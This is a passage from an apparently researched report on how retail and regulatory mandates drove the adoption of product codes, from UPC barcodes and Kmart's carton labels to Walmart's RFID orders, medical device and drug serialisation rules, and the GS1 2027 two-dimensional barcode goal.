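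Their first step was to work out where each industry's goods were sold, using a 1977 census that recorded how much different kinds of shop earned from broad lines of goods. In an invented example of theirs, clothing makers sell $50 million of goods through department stores and $5 million through grocery stores. Of the other goods in department stores, 30% come from registered industries, and of those in grocery stores, 57%. Clothing makers' exposure to the UPC is the average of the two, weighted by sales:

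(50 × 30% + 5 × 57%) / 55 ≈ 32.5%

Leaving out clothing's own registrations matters because clothing makers could register together for reasons unrelated to shops, such as cheaper label printing.

The second step was to follow each manufacturer until the year it registered and estimate how its yearly chance of registering changed with its exposure. The estimate adjusted for the firm's age, its size the year before, the calendar year and whether it owned shops or wholesale businesses. Manufacturers had a 0.34% chance of registering in an average year. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, about 12 percentage points, raised this to 0.67%.

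Third, Basker and Simcoe tested other explanations. Some industries might have taken up barcodes faster than others, so they gave each industry its own starting rate and allowed for its growth. This reduced the estimated effect by about 30%, which would put the higher chance at roughly 0.58% instead of 0.67%. Firms might also have copied their neighbours, but registration among manufacturers in the same postal area had no effect on a firm's chance of registering.

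These results fit a two-sided network effect well, but retailers' orders could also explain them. If Kmart ordered its suppliers of toys, towels and shirts to use barcodes at the same time, registrations would rise together among firms selling to the same shops, even if none of the firms cared how many scanners the shops had. The postal test rules out copying between neighbours, but not this possibility. Basker and Simcoe lack data on individual contracts, so they cannot tell whether a supplier registered to benefit from scanning or because a large customer told it to.

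As with the early grocery figures, registration does not show whether a firm put barcodes on its goods, or on how many of them. Only 40% to 50% of registrations could be matched to census records, though the share was about 70% for registrations from firms with more than $2 million in sales. Manufacturers with unmatched registrations count as unregistered, which probably makes the measured effects smaller than the real ones.

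### Why registered firms grew

Basker and Simcoe also studied how manufacturers fared after registering. The firms that registered had already been growing faster than the others, so Basker and Simcoe paired each one with a firm of similar age, size and recent growth that had not registered by 1992. The partner could come from a different industry, because two firms in the same industry often supply the same shops. The unregistered one might then lose orders to its registered rival, which would exaggerate the benefit of registering.

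Before registration, the paired firms had grown almost identically, as the matching was meant to ensure. In the year of registration, employment at the registering firm rose about 10% relative to its partner, and it rose about another 10% over the next two years. The second increase is less certain, because Basker and Simcoe reported in a summary of an earlier version of the work that employment levelled off after the first 10%.

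As a check, they took the unregistered firms most similar to the registered ones in the same broad industries and treated them as if they had registered. Employment at these firms did not jump, so growth common to the industry cannot explain the result. The employment gain was larger where more of the other suppliers to the same shops had registered. Revenue rose by about as much as employment, but the productivity of manufacturing plants did not change measurably.

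The matching cannot rule out that growing firms chose to register. It compares firms by their past growth, but a manufacturer's managers also know about orders that have not yet affected its employment figures. Suppose a shirt maker wins a contract with Kmart in 1984. It must register to fill the order, and it hires more workers the same year. The firm matched to it, which had grown just as fast until 1983, wins no such contract. The data would show a jump in employment at registration, although the contract caused both the hiring and the registration.

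Basker and Simcoe think it at least as likely that the contract came before registration as that registration brought in the contract. A sudden one-year jump in employment suggests new business, since better stock control would probably have raised employment more gradually. Either way, manufacturers had to register to sell to a large chain. Manufacturing employment as a whole was fairly stable in these years, so some of the growth came at the expense of manufacturers that did not register.

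### How much the orders caused

Peter Abell, an analyst who had represented a supermarket chain on the committee that chose the symbol, told Supermarket News that the Walmart and Kmart requirements "drove adoption significantly". The interviews with clothing makers support his view, and so does the timing in that industry, where registration rose in the early 1980s after years at a low level.

The main benefit of barcodes to clothing makers was keeping or winning the business of chains that asked for them. The makers saw no measurable gain in productivity, and most of the savings went to the shops. They also had to print a different code for every size and colour, whereas a soup company needed only one design for each kind of can. Without those chains, many clothing makers would probably have waited, as many retailers had in the 1970s.

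The UPC was already spreading before Kmart and Walmart issued their orders, and the orders do not account for most of its spread. Groceries had passed 90% marking by 1980, and registrations across all industries were climbing before 1983. Kmart's order also took effect slowly, and five years later suppliers were marking only 22% of clothing by volume. Marking grew fastest between 1988 and 1992, when Walmart's order was in force, the clothing industry had formally adopted the UPC, and other chains were building similar systems. The effects of these causes cannot be separated using the survey.

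On this evidence, the orders probably affected when clothing makers adopted barcodes much more than whether they eventually did. Chains that could reorder by size and colour sold more with less stock, and their competitors had good reason to copy them. The chains kept finding the codes useful, so the orders never lapsed, and nobody can observe what suppliers would have done if they had. Kmart had already been scanning other goods in its stockrooms for two years when it told clothing makers to print barcodes on theirs.

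## Carton labels and radio tags, 1990 to 2026

### Kmart moves from the shirt to the carton

In the early 1990s Kmart, then the largest American mass merchant, followed its order for barcodes on clothing with a similar order for cartons. A product barcode gives every medium blue shirt of one style the same number, which is enough for a checkout. Warehouse workers also need to know which carton has arrived and what is inside it. Kmart told suppliers to label each carton and pallet with its own serial number, in a barcode format called UCC-128. Suppliers also had to send an electronic message before each delivery, listing the contents of every numbered carton. A warehouse worker could then scan the label and record the contents without opening the carton.

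Supply Chain Digest's *RFID Compliance in Retail Supply Chain Follows Bar Code Trajectory* (2007) reports that Kmart gave the new rules to thousands of suppliers, often with only months to meet them, and that Target, Sears and the main department store chains made similar demands. Suppliers complained that they gained little or nothing, and the technical work proved much harder than expected. A firm that had printed one fixed symbol on each product now had to print a different number on every carton, record what its staff had packed and send the list. Years later, thousands of Kmart's suppliers had still not complied.

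Suppliers that did take part faced substantial fines for missing or incorrect labels. Some visited Kmart's warehouses and found that staff did not use the labels when receiving goods. Gilmore (2024), in *The Demise of Kmart and Retail Vendor Compliance*, recalls a deadline of about 90 days, and fines on every carton in a shipment when a single label was wrong. He worked at the time for a company that sold labelling systems, and a colleague saw the labels going unused at the programme's first warehouse, in Ocala, Florida. Gilmore edits Supply Chain Digest, so the two accounts are probably not independent, and both were written long after the events.

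If they are right, Kmart required its suppliers to label cartons before its own warehouses were ready to read the labels, and suppliers' only benefit from labeling was avoiding fines.

According to Supply Chain Digest, suppliers adopted carton labels in large numbers only once barcode scanning was common in warehouses and built into warehouse software, so that meeting a retailer's rule cost little extra. Retailers still enforce these rules. Kohl's (2025), for example, charges suppliers $150 per container plus $1 per carton when missing labels or shipment data prevent it from processing an import shipment.

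Walmart never required these labels. According to Supply Chain Digest's *Walmart Roiling Its Vendor World with New Carton Marking Requirements* (2016), it stuck its own serial barcodes on incoming cases and hoped radio tags would let it skip the carton label.

### Walmart's order of June 2003

The tags Walmart chose have a chip and an antenna but no battery. Radio waves from a reader power the chip, which sends back a number called the Electronic Product Code. The code is 96 bits long and combines a product number like the one in a barcode with a serial number (Hardgrave and Miller, *The Myths and Realities of RFID*, 2006), so two cases of the same paper towels have different codes. A reader can pick up hundreds of tags a second from 10 to 30 feet away without a line of sight, although water absorbs the radio waves and metal reflects them.

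On June 11, 2003, Walmart's chief information officer, Linda Dillman, told a retail conference that the company would ask its 100 largest suppliers to tag pallets and cases by January 1, 2005. According to RFID Journal's *Wal-Mart Draws Line in the Sand* (2003), she expected tagging to become a requirement in time, as electronic ordering had. Material Handling & Logistics' *Wal-Mart Takes the Lead in Driving RFID Through the Supply Chain* (2003) reported that she also challenged tag makers to cut the price to 25 cents or less per case. In August, Walmart said all its suppliers would have to tag pallets and cases by the end of 2006.

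The plan shrank within months. A timeline that Gilmore compiled in 2009 and reprinted in *RFID in the Supply Chain* (2018) shows that by November 2003 Walmart wanted tags only on goods going to three distribution centres in Texas. In December 2004 Walmart let the deadline slip to early February, partly because some suppliers had ordered their tags too late.

### "Technically compliant"

By January 2005 Walmart had readers in the three distribution centres, 104 stores and 36 branches of Sam's Club, its warehouse chain. The 100 suppliers and 37 volunteers were due to take part. That year Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reported that Walmart was boasting of 100% compliance.

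To comply, each supplier had to tag the products on a list it had negotiated with Walmart. In December 2004 The New York Times reported that only 40 suppliers would tag everything they sent to the three centres, and that some would tag as little as 2%. A survey of 24 companies by the research firm ARC Advisory Group, summarised in Food Engineering, found that one large supplier had agreed to tag more than 700 products, while many others, some of them very large, had agreed to fewer than a dozen. Kara Romanow of AMR Research predicted that almost every supplier would be "technically compliant" (Schuman, 2004, *Wal-Mart Gives Suppliers RFID Holiday Gift*). She expected most to tag between two and ten products, sometimes one product in several colours or flavours.

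Walmart said that suppliers would tag an average of 65% of the goods they sent to the three centres. Romanow suspected that small firms and volunteers, which could tag their whole range cheaply, had raised this average. In an average across suppliers, a volunteer with three products counts as much as Procter & Gamble. The two accounts could both be true. If 40 of 137 suppliers tagged everything, the other 97 had to average about 50% for the overall figure to reach 65%. They could have reached that by tagging a handful of products each if they sold few products, or if a few best-sellers made up most of their volume.

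A count of tagged products avoids this problem. When researchers at the University of Arkansas began a study of Walmart's stores in February 2005, they found 4,554 products with tags, an average of 33 for each of the 137 suppliers. If one supplier accounted for 700, the average for the others was 28. The tagged products made up less than a tenth of the products in any type of Walmart store, so most products on the shelves arrived without a tag, whatever share of their Texas shipments the suppliers tagged.

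Many suppliers left their factories and warehouses as they were and stuck tags on cases just before shipping them to Texas, a method the trade called "slap and ship". The research firm Forrester recommended this in 2004 as the quickest way to satisfy Walmart, but tags applied so late did not help the suppliers' own operations.

### Fewer empty shelves

Walmart commissioned the Arkansas study to find out whether the tags kept shelves fuller. Hardgrave, Waller and Miller (2005) picked 12 of the 104 equipped stores at random for *Does RFID Reduce Out of Stocks?* and matched them with 12 stores that had no readers. From February 14 to September 12, 2005, a contractor's staff walked every store each day and scanned the label of each product whose shelf space was empty.

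The readers recorded each tagged case as it entered the back room, went through the door to the sales floor and reached the box crusher. They could not detect what was on a shelf because the tags were on the cases. Walmart's computers therefore combined these records with checkout sales to work out when a shelf needed refilling, which a worker previously had to notice. RFID Journal's *EPC Reduces Out-of-Stocks at Wal-Mart* (2005) gives the example of a shelf that holds 48 bottles of shampoo. Once customers had bought about 40, the system added the shampoo to a list of goods for staff to fetch from the back room.

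The researchers recorded a baseline for eight weeks. From mid-April the system could add up to ten products per department each day, and from late June it had no limit.

| Empty shelf spaces per week, among the 4,554 products | Stores with readers | Matched stores without |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic list | 474 | 408 |
| Limited list | 399 | 406 |
| Unlimited list | 352 | 387 |
| Change from first to last | −26% | −5% |

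Subtracting the improvement in the matched stores leaves a reduction of about 21%. Walmart had announced 16% in October 2005. The first version of the analysis included comparison stores whose partners had dropped out, which exaggerated the improvement in stores without readers. Hardgrave and colleagues corrected this in 2007.

Neither the stores nor the scanning crews knew which products the researchers were following. Untagged products in the equipped stores improved about as slowly as products in the stores without readers, so a general tidying-up of the equipped stores cannot explain the result. But Walmart paid for the work, and the head of its RFID programme, Simon Langford, co-wrote the later journal version, *Measuring the Impact of RFID on Out of Stocks at Wal-Mart* (Hardgrave, Langford and colleagues, 2008). Five of the 12 equipped stores stopped receiving tagged goods partway through,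 so the final comparison covers seven stores and their partners. The equipped stores also began with more empty shelves, which left them more room to improve. The study did not measure sales.

### What one case cost and earned

Forrester's model, which RFID Journal's *Suppliers Must 'Slap and Ship'* (2004) describes, shows what the order would have cost a supplier that met it in full. It concerns an invented manufacturer that ships 15 million cases, worth $20 each, to the three Texas centres. Tagging would cost it $9.1 million including the first year of operation. Dividing by the number of cases gives:

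| Item | Cost per case |
|---|---|
| Tags | 49 cents |
| Readers, servers and other hardware | 2 cents |
| Software, consultants, labour, testing and training | 10 cents |
| Total | 61 cents |

Forrester advised suppliers to plan on paying at least 40 cents per radio tag in the near term. A printed barcode cost about a tenth of a cent.

The Arkansas result allows an estimate of the supplier's gain. Hardgrave and colleagues cite a 2003 industry study that put sales lost to empty shelves at about 2.6% for suppliers and 3.4% for retailers. If tags prevented 21% of those losses, a supplier would sell about 0.55% more, or 11 cents on a $20 case. Its profit would be smaller, because it would have to make the extra goods. Even at Dillman's target of 25 cents, the tag would have cost more than twice the extra revenue. If we assume, for illustration, a profit of 30 cents on each extra dollar of sales,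 a case would have to be worth about $150 before a 25-cent tag paid for itself. That might be true of a boxed printer but not of a case of paper towels.

Walmart was in a much better position than its suppliers, who paid for the tags while it got most of the benefit. According to Packaging World's *RFID costs to packagers estimated*, the consultants A.T. Kearney put the retailer's cost at $400,000 per distribution centre and $100,000 per store, most of it fixed. For a store that sells $50 million of goods a year and keeps 25 cents of each extra dollar of sales, preventing 21% of lost sales by tagging every case would add about $360,000 of sales and $90,000 of profit a year. The store's equipment would pay for itself in little more than a year.

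For most goods, then, tagging was unviable for suppliers in the sense used earlier, and they had good reason to tag as little as Walmart would accept. Their spending fits this. AMR Research had estimated that a manufacturer shipping 50 million cases a year would need to spend $13 million to $23 million, but a later survey of 137 Walmart suppliers, which Hardgrave and Miller cite, found a median of about $200,000. They attribute part of the difference to falling prices and easier installation, and part to slap and ship. At 49 cents each, $200,000 would buy tags for less than 3% of the cases in Forrester's model, with nothing left for tag readers.

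ARC found higher spending, with about 40% of the leading suppliers spending $1 million to $2 million, but it surveyed companies that were actively investing. Bayer, one of the larger suppliers, still saw the order as a cost. Its project manager said in eWeek's *Grasping Product Movement, Tighter Collaboration with RFID* (2005) that compliance alone was "nothing more than a significant tax on your business".

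Suppliers could gain more from data on promotions. Gillette used tags to track its promotional goods and found that 38% of stores had not put them out in time. Sales were 48% higher in the stores that had. Stores that run promotions well may also sell more for other reasons, so fixing the delays might not have closed the whole gap. Gillette could gain any of these extra sales only if Walmart's staff acted on the data.

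### The programme stalls, 2006 to 2009

Walmart had hoped to equip as many as 12 of its roughly 130 distribution centres by January 2006. Baseline's *Wal-Mart's Faltering RFID Initiative*, a 2007 cover story, reports that the company stopped at five. The next 200 suppliers were also due to start tagging in January 2006, but few did so in any meaningful way. Dillman moved to another post that April, and her successor, Rollin Ford, promoted the programme less. By 2007 about 600 suppliers were involved, or 1% of the 60,000 that Walmart had originally told to tag everything by the end of 2006.

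Gilmore considers the programme dead by 2006, which is a little early. Walmart was still adding readers to stores, and in May 2007 Ford told a conference that stock-outs had improved by 30% where it used RFID. Company-wide figures showed no such benefit, but so few goods carried tags that these totals could hardly have shown an effect either way. In the first quarter of 2007, inventory grew by 9% and sales by 5.6%, missing Walmart's goal of holding inventory growth to half of sales growth.

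In October 2007 Walmart largely gave up on tagged pallets and cases for its main stores. It concentrated on Sam's Club, promotional displays, and tests of whether tags could help manage particular product categories.

Sam's Club introduced the programme's first charges four and a half years after Dillman's announcement. RFID Journal's *Sam's Club Tells Suppliers to Tag or Pay* (2008) describes a letter of January 7, 2008, that required suppliers to tag every full single-product pallet bound for one distribution centre in DeSoto, Texas, or for the stores it served. From February 1 they would pay $2 for each untagged pallet, and the fee would later rise to $3. Sam's Club described the fee as its own cost of applying the tag.

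A year later Sam's Club cut the fee from $2 a pallet to 12 cents, its new estimate of that cost, and postponed the wider rollout. The $2 fee had given regular suppliers a reason to buy tags and a reader, but the lower fee left them almost none because they could pay it instead.

In February 2009 Procter & Gamble, one of the first eight suppliers to send Walmart tagged goods, ended its trial of tags on promotional displays. The company said it had confirmed the benefits, and its statement implied that Walmart's stores were not acting on the tag data.

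Supply Chain Digest later wrote that most suppliers had ignored Walmart's order and that Walmart never enforced it. This account overlooks the Sam's Club fees but is nearly right about the main stores. Kmart had failed differently, by fining suppliers for labels that its warehouses did not read. Walmart installed the readers, but suppliers gained little from tagging and, for years, faced no penalty for not doing it.

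### Why tags worked on clothes

Radio tagging took off on the sales floor, with tags on individual garments. In 2007 Supply Chain Digest had predicted that it would take off once manufacturers could use the tags in their own warehouses.

In *Can RFID save brick-and-mortar retailers after all?* (O'Connor, 2014), Bill Hardgrave, who led the Arkansas research, says that starting with the supply chain "almost seems silly". Many warehouses already tracked stock so accurately that tags could add little. Stores are much less orderly because customers move things and buy unpredictably. A rack of clothes can also look full but lack the size or colour a customer wants.

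Marks & Spencer, the British retailer, began tagging men's suits, shirts and ties in one store in April 2003, two months before Dillman's announcement. It extended the trial to nine stores a year later and then planned to reach 53 in spring 2006. Several privacy and civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, objected to tags on individual products and called for a halt. Marks & Spencer responded to its own customers' concerns with leaflets explaining that they could throw the tag away and that its checkouts would not read it. Walmart's current rules also require tags that customers can remove.

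Macy's began using radio tags in 2009 at a Bloomingdale's store in New York, where it tagged nearly everything itself. A worker could count a rack of shirts by walking around it with a hand-held reader, then use the reader to find a missing size in the stockroom. Macy's could count its stock once or twice a year with barcodes and up to 24 times a year with tags. Its head of logistics said the tags kept the accuracy of its stock records in the high-90-percent range. Accurate records had become more valuable because customers were checking on their phones whether a store had an item.

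The accuracy figure is the company's own. *Does RFID Improve Inventory Accuracy?*, by Hardgrave, Aloysius and colleagues in the same Arkansas group, reports a controlled test of stock records, but for air fresheners. Over 23 weeks, errors in the records fell in eight Walmart stores that used tags, compared with eight that did not. For clothes, the strongest evidence is that Macy's kept expanding the system after testing it at its own expense. In 2014, while installing readers in all 850 of its stores, Macy's asked many more suppliers to attach tags. It aimed to have half of the suppliers that regularly restocked it doing so by the end of the summer. Those suppliers could be confident that Macy's would read their tags, whereas Kmart had ordered its carton labels before its warehouses were ready to use them.

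Tags also suit clothes because cloth contains no liquid or metal, and because the chip can go in the price label a garment already carries, so the supplier needs no extra step. The price of tags fell by about 80% in the decade to 2022, according to a research firm cited in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Walmart expands RFID tag system*.

### What retailers require in 2026

Walmart returned to tagging, starting with clothing. According to *Walmart's RFID Mandate* (2025), a guide by the tag seller atlasRFIDstore, Walmart announced a tagging rule for all clothing in 2020 and suppliers had to comply by 2022. Home goods, toys, electronics and sporting goods followed in 2022 and 2023. In February 2024 Walmart added nine more categories and barred untagged goods in those categories from its stores, according to RRD's *A Guide to Walmart's Latest RFID Mandate* (2024). Walmart's rules for Canada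 and Mexico also cover all clothing.

These rules make token compliance much harder. Walmart's *RFID Playbook General Merchandise* (2024) lists whole departments, including kitchenware, books, paint and car parts, whereas the 2003 programme let each supplier negotiate which products to tag. A draft extension, Walmart (2024), covers personal care, pet products, non-prescription medicines, beauty and baby goods, with no minimum price. Suppliers must send sample tags to a laboratory at Auburn University for approval before they ship, and must pay for any tagging errors found in stores. The draft exempts products if the laboratory finds that tags will not work on them, and it refers suppliers of liquids and metal tins to the laboratory for advice. Walmart is still testing tags in its fresh food departments, according to Packaging World's *Walmart Taps AI, RFID, and PCR to Cut Waste Across its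 Operations*.

Other chains, including Macy's, Nordstrom, Zara and Lowe's, have their own requirements. A 2020 Accenture survey, cited by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, found that 47% of North American retailers had fully adopted RFID.

In 2026 Walmart also returned to tagging cartons. Packaging World's *Pilot from Walmart, Hanes/Gildan Teaches Cartons to Talk via RFID, 2D* (2026) describes an eight-week trial that GS1's American organisation led with Walmart and the clothing maker Hanesbrands. Hanesbrands shipped about 30,000 cartons holding half a million garments. Each carton's tag held a serial number and the web address of the sender's database, so any warehouse on the route could look up what the carton should contain and check it against the tags on the garments inside. Readers detected 99.9998% of the items in distribution centres and 97% in stores. Both companies already had nearly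 all the equipment, because Walmart's clothing was, in the words of a Walmart manager, "100% saturated" with item tags, and the only new reader was at one loading dock.

Kmart's carton labels had a similar purpose, but in this trial the supplier also had a use for the data. When a retailer claims that a carton arrived short, the supplier can show where RFID readers last detected each garment. Hanesbrands' customer operations director called such disputes a "multimillion-dollar issue" for the company. Jonathan Gregory of GS1 US, who led the trial, acknowledges that brands still bear much of the cost of tagging, while the benefits often come in the shop. RFID世界网's *沃尔玛试点服装外箱RFID标准化追踪，标签需求量有望进一步扩容* (2026), a Chinese trade report from the end of July, says that Walmart had not set a date for making carton tags compulsory.

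## Codes on medicines, medical devices and retail packs, 2007 to 2026

Walmart can set rules for tags because its suppliers need its orders. Few hospitals or pharmacies have such power over manufacturers, so governments have set the rules for medicines and medical devices. A regulator can bind every manufacturer, and it can also order hospitals and pharmacies to read the codes that manufacturers print. By contrast, no law or single buyer requires the new barcode that shops are preparing for, and the industry has only set itself a date for it.

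### A number for every medical device

In 2007 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to create an identification system for medical devices, and the agency issued its rule in 2013. The unique device identifier (UDI) has two parts. One identifies the manufacturer and model, as a retail product number does, and the other gives details such as the batch, serial number or expiry date. The manufacturer prints both on the label and files a description of the device in an FDA database. If hospitals clean and reuse a device, the device itself must also carry a permanent mark. For low-risk products sold in shops, such as bandages, the ordinary UPC is enough.

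FDA began with the devices that could do most harm. FDA's *UDI Compliance Policies and UDI Rule Compliance Dates* gives these deadlines for labels and database entries:

| Devices | Deadline in the 2013 rule | General postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Class III, the highest risk, such as pacemakers | September 24, 2014 | None, but firms could ask for an extra year |
| Other implants and life-supporting devices | September 24, 2015 | None |
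| Class II, such as infusion pumps | September 24, 2016 | None |
| Class I, the lowest risk, and unclassified | September 24, 2018 | Labels to September 24, 2022; database to December 8, 2022 |

FDA first moved the deadline for marking Class I devices to 2020. According to Medtech Insight's *Class I Device-Makers Get Wiggle Room*, the agency and the industry wanted time to work out how to get the identifiers into electronic health systems. FDA therefore delayed marking partly because those systems were not ready to use the identifiers. It later moved the deadline again, to 2022. FDA (2022) describes a system designed to be phased in over seven years, but it took nine.

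Manufacturers of the riskier devices could not delay as long, and by May 2025 the database had several million records. FDA's *GUDID Records and Submission Compliance Dates* (2025) counts 7,415 companies in the United States, 1,417 in China and 573 in Germany. The 13 countries with more than 100 companies each have nearly 12,000 in total. About 29% of the records are for implants and their accessories. As with UPC registrations, a record does not prove that every package carries a readable code, but a device maker that leaves the identifier off breaks the law.

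### Hospitals that do not record the number

The American rule does not require hospitals to scan anything. The government certifies electronic patient-record systems only if they can store a unique device identifier (UDI), but hospitals do not have to use the feature. In 2021 *Preliminary feasibility assessment of CDM-based active surveillance* concluded that the identifier had had limited effect because it appeared in neither patient records nor insurance claims. Some large hospital groups, however, had begun to record it for implants.

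A hospital that wants to use the identifier must upgrade its record and stock-keeping software and train its staff. In return, one scan replaces typing in the manufacturer, product type and serial number, and the software can reorder stock and warn of expiry dates. The largest benefit comes later and is less predictable. If a manufacturer recalls a batch of hip implants, a hospital that scanned each implant into the patient's record can list the affected patients at once, while other hospitals must search their operation notes. But most implants are never recalled, and much of the benefit of knowing which ones fail goes to regulators, researchers and patients elsewhere.

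Some governments require hospitals to record identifiers. European Union rules require this for certain high-risk implants, according to *The European Medical Device Regulation*, a 2022 guide for biomedical engineers. At that time, the central European database of device details was late and unavailable. South Korea requires the identifiers of implants to be documented. But in a study there of people on peritoneal dialysis, a treatment that uses a tube placed in the abdomen, the data showed only that a patient had a dialysis catheter. *Exploring the Possibility of Medical Device Surveillance in Patients on Peritoneal Dialysis* (2025) explains that the research data came from billing codes, which do not identify the product or batch, and that device identifiers were not routinely transferred into the research data.

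The billing codes match the identifiers poorly, so the South Korean insurance system could not use much of the work manufacturers had done to register their devices. *Research on the construction of a digital medical consumables asset management system* (2026) reports figures by Choi and colleagues showing that manufacturers there had registered 1,979,655 identifiers, but only 32.62% of the 42,171 codes used in insurance claims had any registered identifier. Those codes had 53 identifiers each on average, so a claim with one of them still leaves about 53 possible devices.

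England has tried to make scanning useful to the hospitals themselves. The National Health Service's Scan4Safety programme puts barcodes on patients, products and places, so that one system can track stock and link a device to the person who received it. Lichtner, Irnazarow and colleagues (2026), in *Complexities and capabilities of Scan4Safety in NHS hospitals*, studied how one of the programme's demonstrator sites adopted it. The aims they list include patient safety, less waste and more efficient stock control. A hospital can count the savings from the last two every month, without waiting for a recall.

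### Serial numbers on American medicines

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act, which became law on November 27, 2013, is meant to keep counterfeit and stolen medicines out of pharmacies. Manufacturers must print on each pack a square code that contains the product number, a serial number, the batch and the expiry date. A manufacturer that sells a pack must send the buyer an electronic record that includes the serial number, and so must a wholesaler that sells the pack to a pharmacy. A pharmacy that suspects some of its stock is fake must check the serial numbers of at least three packs, or 10% of the suspect stock if that is more.

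Congress gave the industry ten years to print serial numbers on medicine packs and start checking them. Manufacturers had to print the numbers by November 2017, and FDA allowed them one extra year. Checking the numbers proved harder. From November 2019, wholesalers were supposed to check the serial numbers of returned packs before reselling them, but FDA postponed this to 2020 and then to 2023 after companies said the systems were not ready.

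The final stage, the electronic exchange of records for every single pack, was due on November 27, 2023. FDA has postponed it for everybody at least twice:

| Business | First postponed to | Then to | Then to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | November 27, 2024 | May 27, 2025 | |
| Wholesalers | November 27, 2024 | August 27, 2025 | |
| Pharmacies with 26 or more employees | November 27, 2024 | November 27, 2025 | |
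| Smaller pharmacies | November 27, 2024 | November 27, 2026 | November 27, 2027 |

FDA called the first of these years a stabilisation period. According to FDA's *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Exemptions* (2024), companies needed the time to build their systems, find faults in them and let them mature. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA again delays Drug Supply Chain Security Act enforcement* says the agency acted after hearing from pharmacy organisations. FDA offered the staggered 2025 dates to firms that were already connecting their systems to their trading partners'. The dates follow the path of a medicine from factory to pharmacy. It makes sense for the manufacturer's deadline to come first, because a wholesaler cannot pass on a record it has not received.

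FDA treats a pharmacy as small if the company that owns it employs no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and qualified technicians. Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) says these pharmacies have difficulty because they lack the resources to build or buy systems that exchange and check data for each pack. In August 2026 FDA extended their exemption by another year. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* says the agency needs the time to finish a study of small pharmacies, publish the results for comment and hold a public meeting. *A Refill on Relief*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, adds that the exemption is automatic and lets small pharmacies and their suppliers keep their current methods. If FDA keeps to the new date, the law will apply in full fourteen years after it was passed.

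FDA's deadlines are also harder to enforce than Walmart's were. If FDA stopped a rural pharmacy from selling medicines because its software could not receive the records, patients might go without treatment, whereas Walmart's customers can buy other towels if it refuses a supplier's untagged ones. Everyone in the industry knows this, so a legal deadline puts less pressure on pharmacies than it appears to, and those that postpone the expense have so far been right to expect more time.

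### The European check at the counter

The European Union's rule for medicines also requires a square code with a serial number, mainly on prescription medicines, and a seal that shows whether the pack has been opened. But the main check happens at the pharmacy counter. Since February 9, 2019, manufacturers have had to upload every serial number to a shared system of databases that they fund. The pharmacist scans each pack before handing it to a patient, and the system checks that the number exists and is still active. If so, it marks the number as supplied. Italy and Greece, which already had national systems, had until 2025 to join.

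If a counterfeiter copied the code from one genuine pack onto 1,000 fake ones and sold them across Europe, a scanner alone could not tell the packs apart. But once a pharmacist had scanned any one of the 1,001 packs, the database would reject the other 1,000. The American system can also catch these fakes, because their serial number would not match the records the wholesaler sent, but only if somebody compares the packs with the records. American pharmacies have no duty to scan each pack as they dispense it.

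The European design was also easier for a small pharmacy to join, because the pharmacy needed a scanner and a connection to one national database. American law did not create a central database, so an American pharmacy must be able to receive and store records from each of its suppliers. European manufacturers pay for the databases, whereas a small American pharmacy must pay for a system whose main benefit, fewer fakes in the supply chain, goes mostly to others.

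The American law delayed printing by one year and small pharmacies' part of the data exchange by four. American device makers must mark nearly everything they sell, but hospitals don't have to record the codes. Legal duties have therefore led to marking much more reliably than to reading, apparently mainly because of how lawmakers wrote and enforced them. Europe's medicines rule made reading part of every sale. It also made evasion easy for regulators to notice, because a pack sold without a scan stays active in the database.

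### Tills that can read a square code by 2027

The striped retail barcode holds only a product number. A two-dimensional code, such as a QR code, can also hold an expiry date and a batch number. A till that reads these could block the sale of expired meat, or of one contaminated batch while the rest stays on sale.

In a joint statement, GS1 (2024) and a group of large companies said that by the end of 2027 manufacturers should widely print square codes and retailers around the world should be able to scan them. GS1 (2026) states the goal more narrowly, as all tills being able to read a defined set of square codes as well as the striped ones. Tills need only extract the product number from either kind, so a shop could meet the goal without using the expiry date.

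No company faces a penalty for missing the target date. GS1 UK's *The transition is already happening* tells members that there is no mandate or fixed deadline, and that they will need the striped barcode until most retailers can scan the new codes. GS1 Germany tells manufacturers that they may keep using only the striped barcode.

A manufacturer that adopts the square code has to print the striped barcode too for now, because it sells the same pack through many chains. If it removed the striped barcode when 90% of its retailers' tills could read the square code, cashiers at the other 10% would have to type in the number by hand. Printing both protects shops that have not upgraded, but it also removes most of the pressure on them to do so. In the 1970s a shop without a scanner lost the savings that barcodes offered, whereas a shop that cannot read square codes today can keep scanning the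 striped ones.

Two codes on one pack can also cause problems at the till, where a scanner that reads both may charge the customer twice or slow the queue. GS1 therefore defines scanning modes. In one, the till takes only the product number from whichever code it reads. In another, it looks for the square code first and uses the striped one if it cannot read the square one within a set time.

### Scanners are the easy part

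GS1's paper does not give the share of tills that already meet the goal, and the available figures cover only equipment, intentions or single chains. Reading a square code requires a scanner that takes a picture, because a laser scanner reads in one direction only. NACS's *How to Prepare for Sunrise 2027* (2025), an interview sponsored by GS1's American organisation, says most current tills have picture-taking scanners. That organisation also ran a pilot with three national retailers that had installed these scanners. According to the Shop! Association, a retail trade body, testing still found problems in scanning the codes, processing them and storing the data. Nordqvist's *Retailers prepare to scan 2D barcodes at checkout under GS1's 2027 goal* (2026) points out that a scanner may recognise a square code that the till's software cannot handle.

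GS1 Australia's *How to Get Started with Using 2D Barcodes in Retail* reports that retailers that have begun the upgrade say it takes at least 12 to 18 months. A chain that started in December 2026 would therefore finish in December 2027 at the earliest. In June 2024, a survey for GS1 UK questioned 507 British executives, about half of them at retailers and half at manufacturers (GS1 UK, *QR codes to lead the way in retail transparency*). It found that 52% planned to start building the capability to use QR codes within two years, but a plan to start is only weak evidence that they will finish by 2027.

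EHI Retail Institute's *Checkout-Trends 2026* (2026) surveyed 50 retailers in German-speaking countries and found that their till hardware was 5.9 years old on average, up from 5.5 in 2024, and their software 6.9 years old. Only 22% planned to replace all their hardware in the next two years, though 52% planned to renew individual parts and about half planned to change their software. Some could add support for square codes as part of that work, as food manufacturers added the UPC to labels they already had to redesign in 1973. Four large scanner makers, Datalogic, Honeywell, Newland and Zebra, have publicly committed to the 2027 goal, according to GS1 NZ.

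### Shops start with their own products

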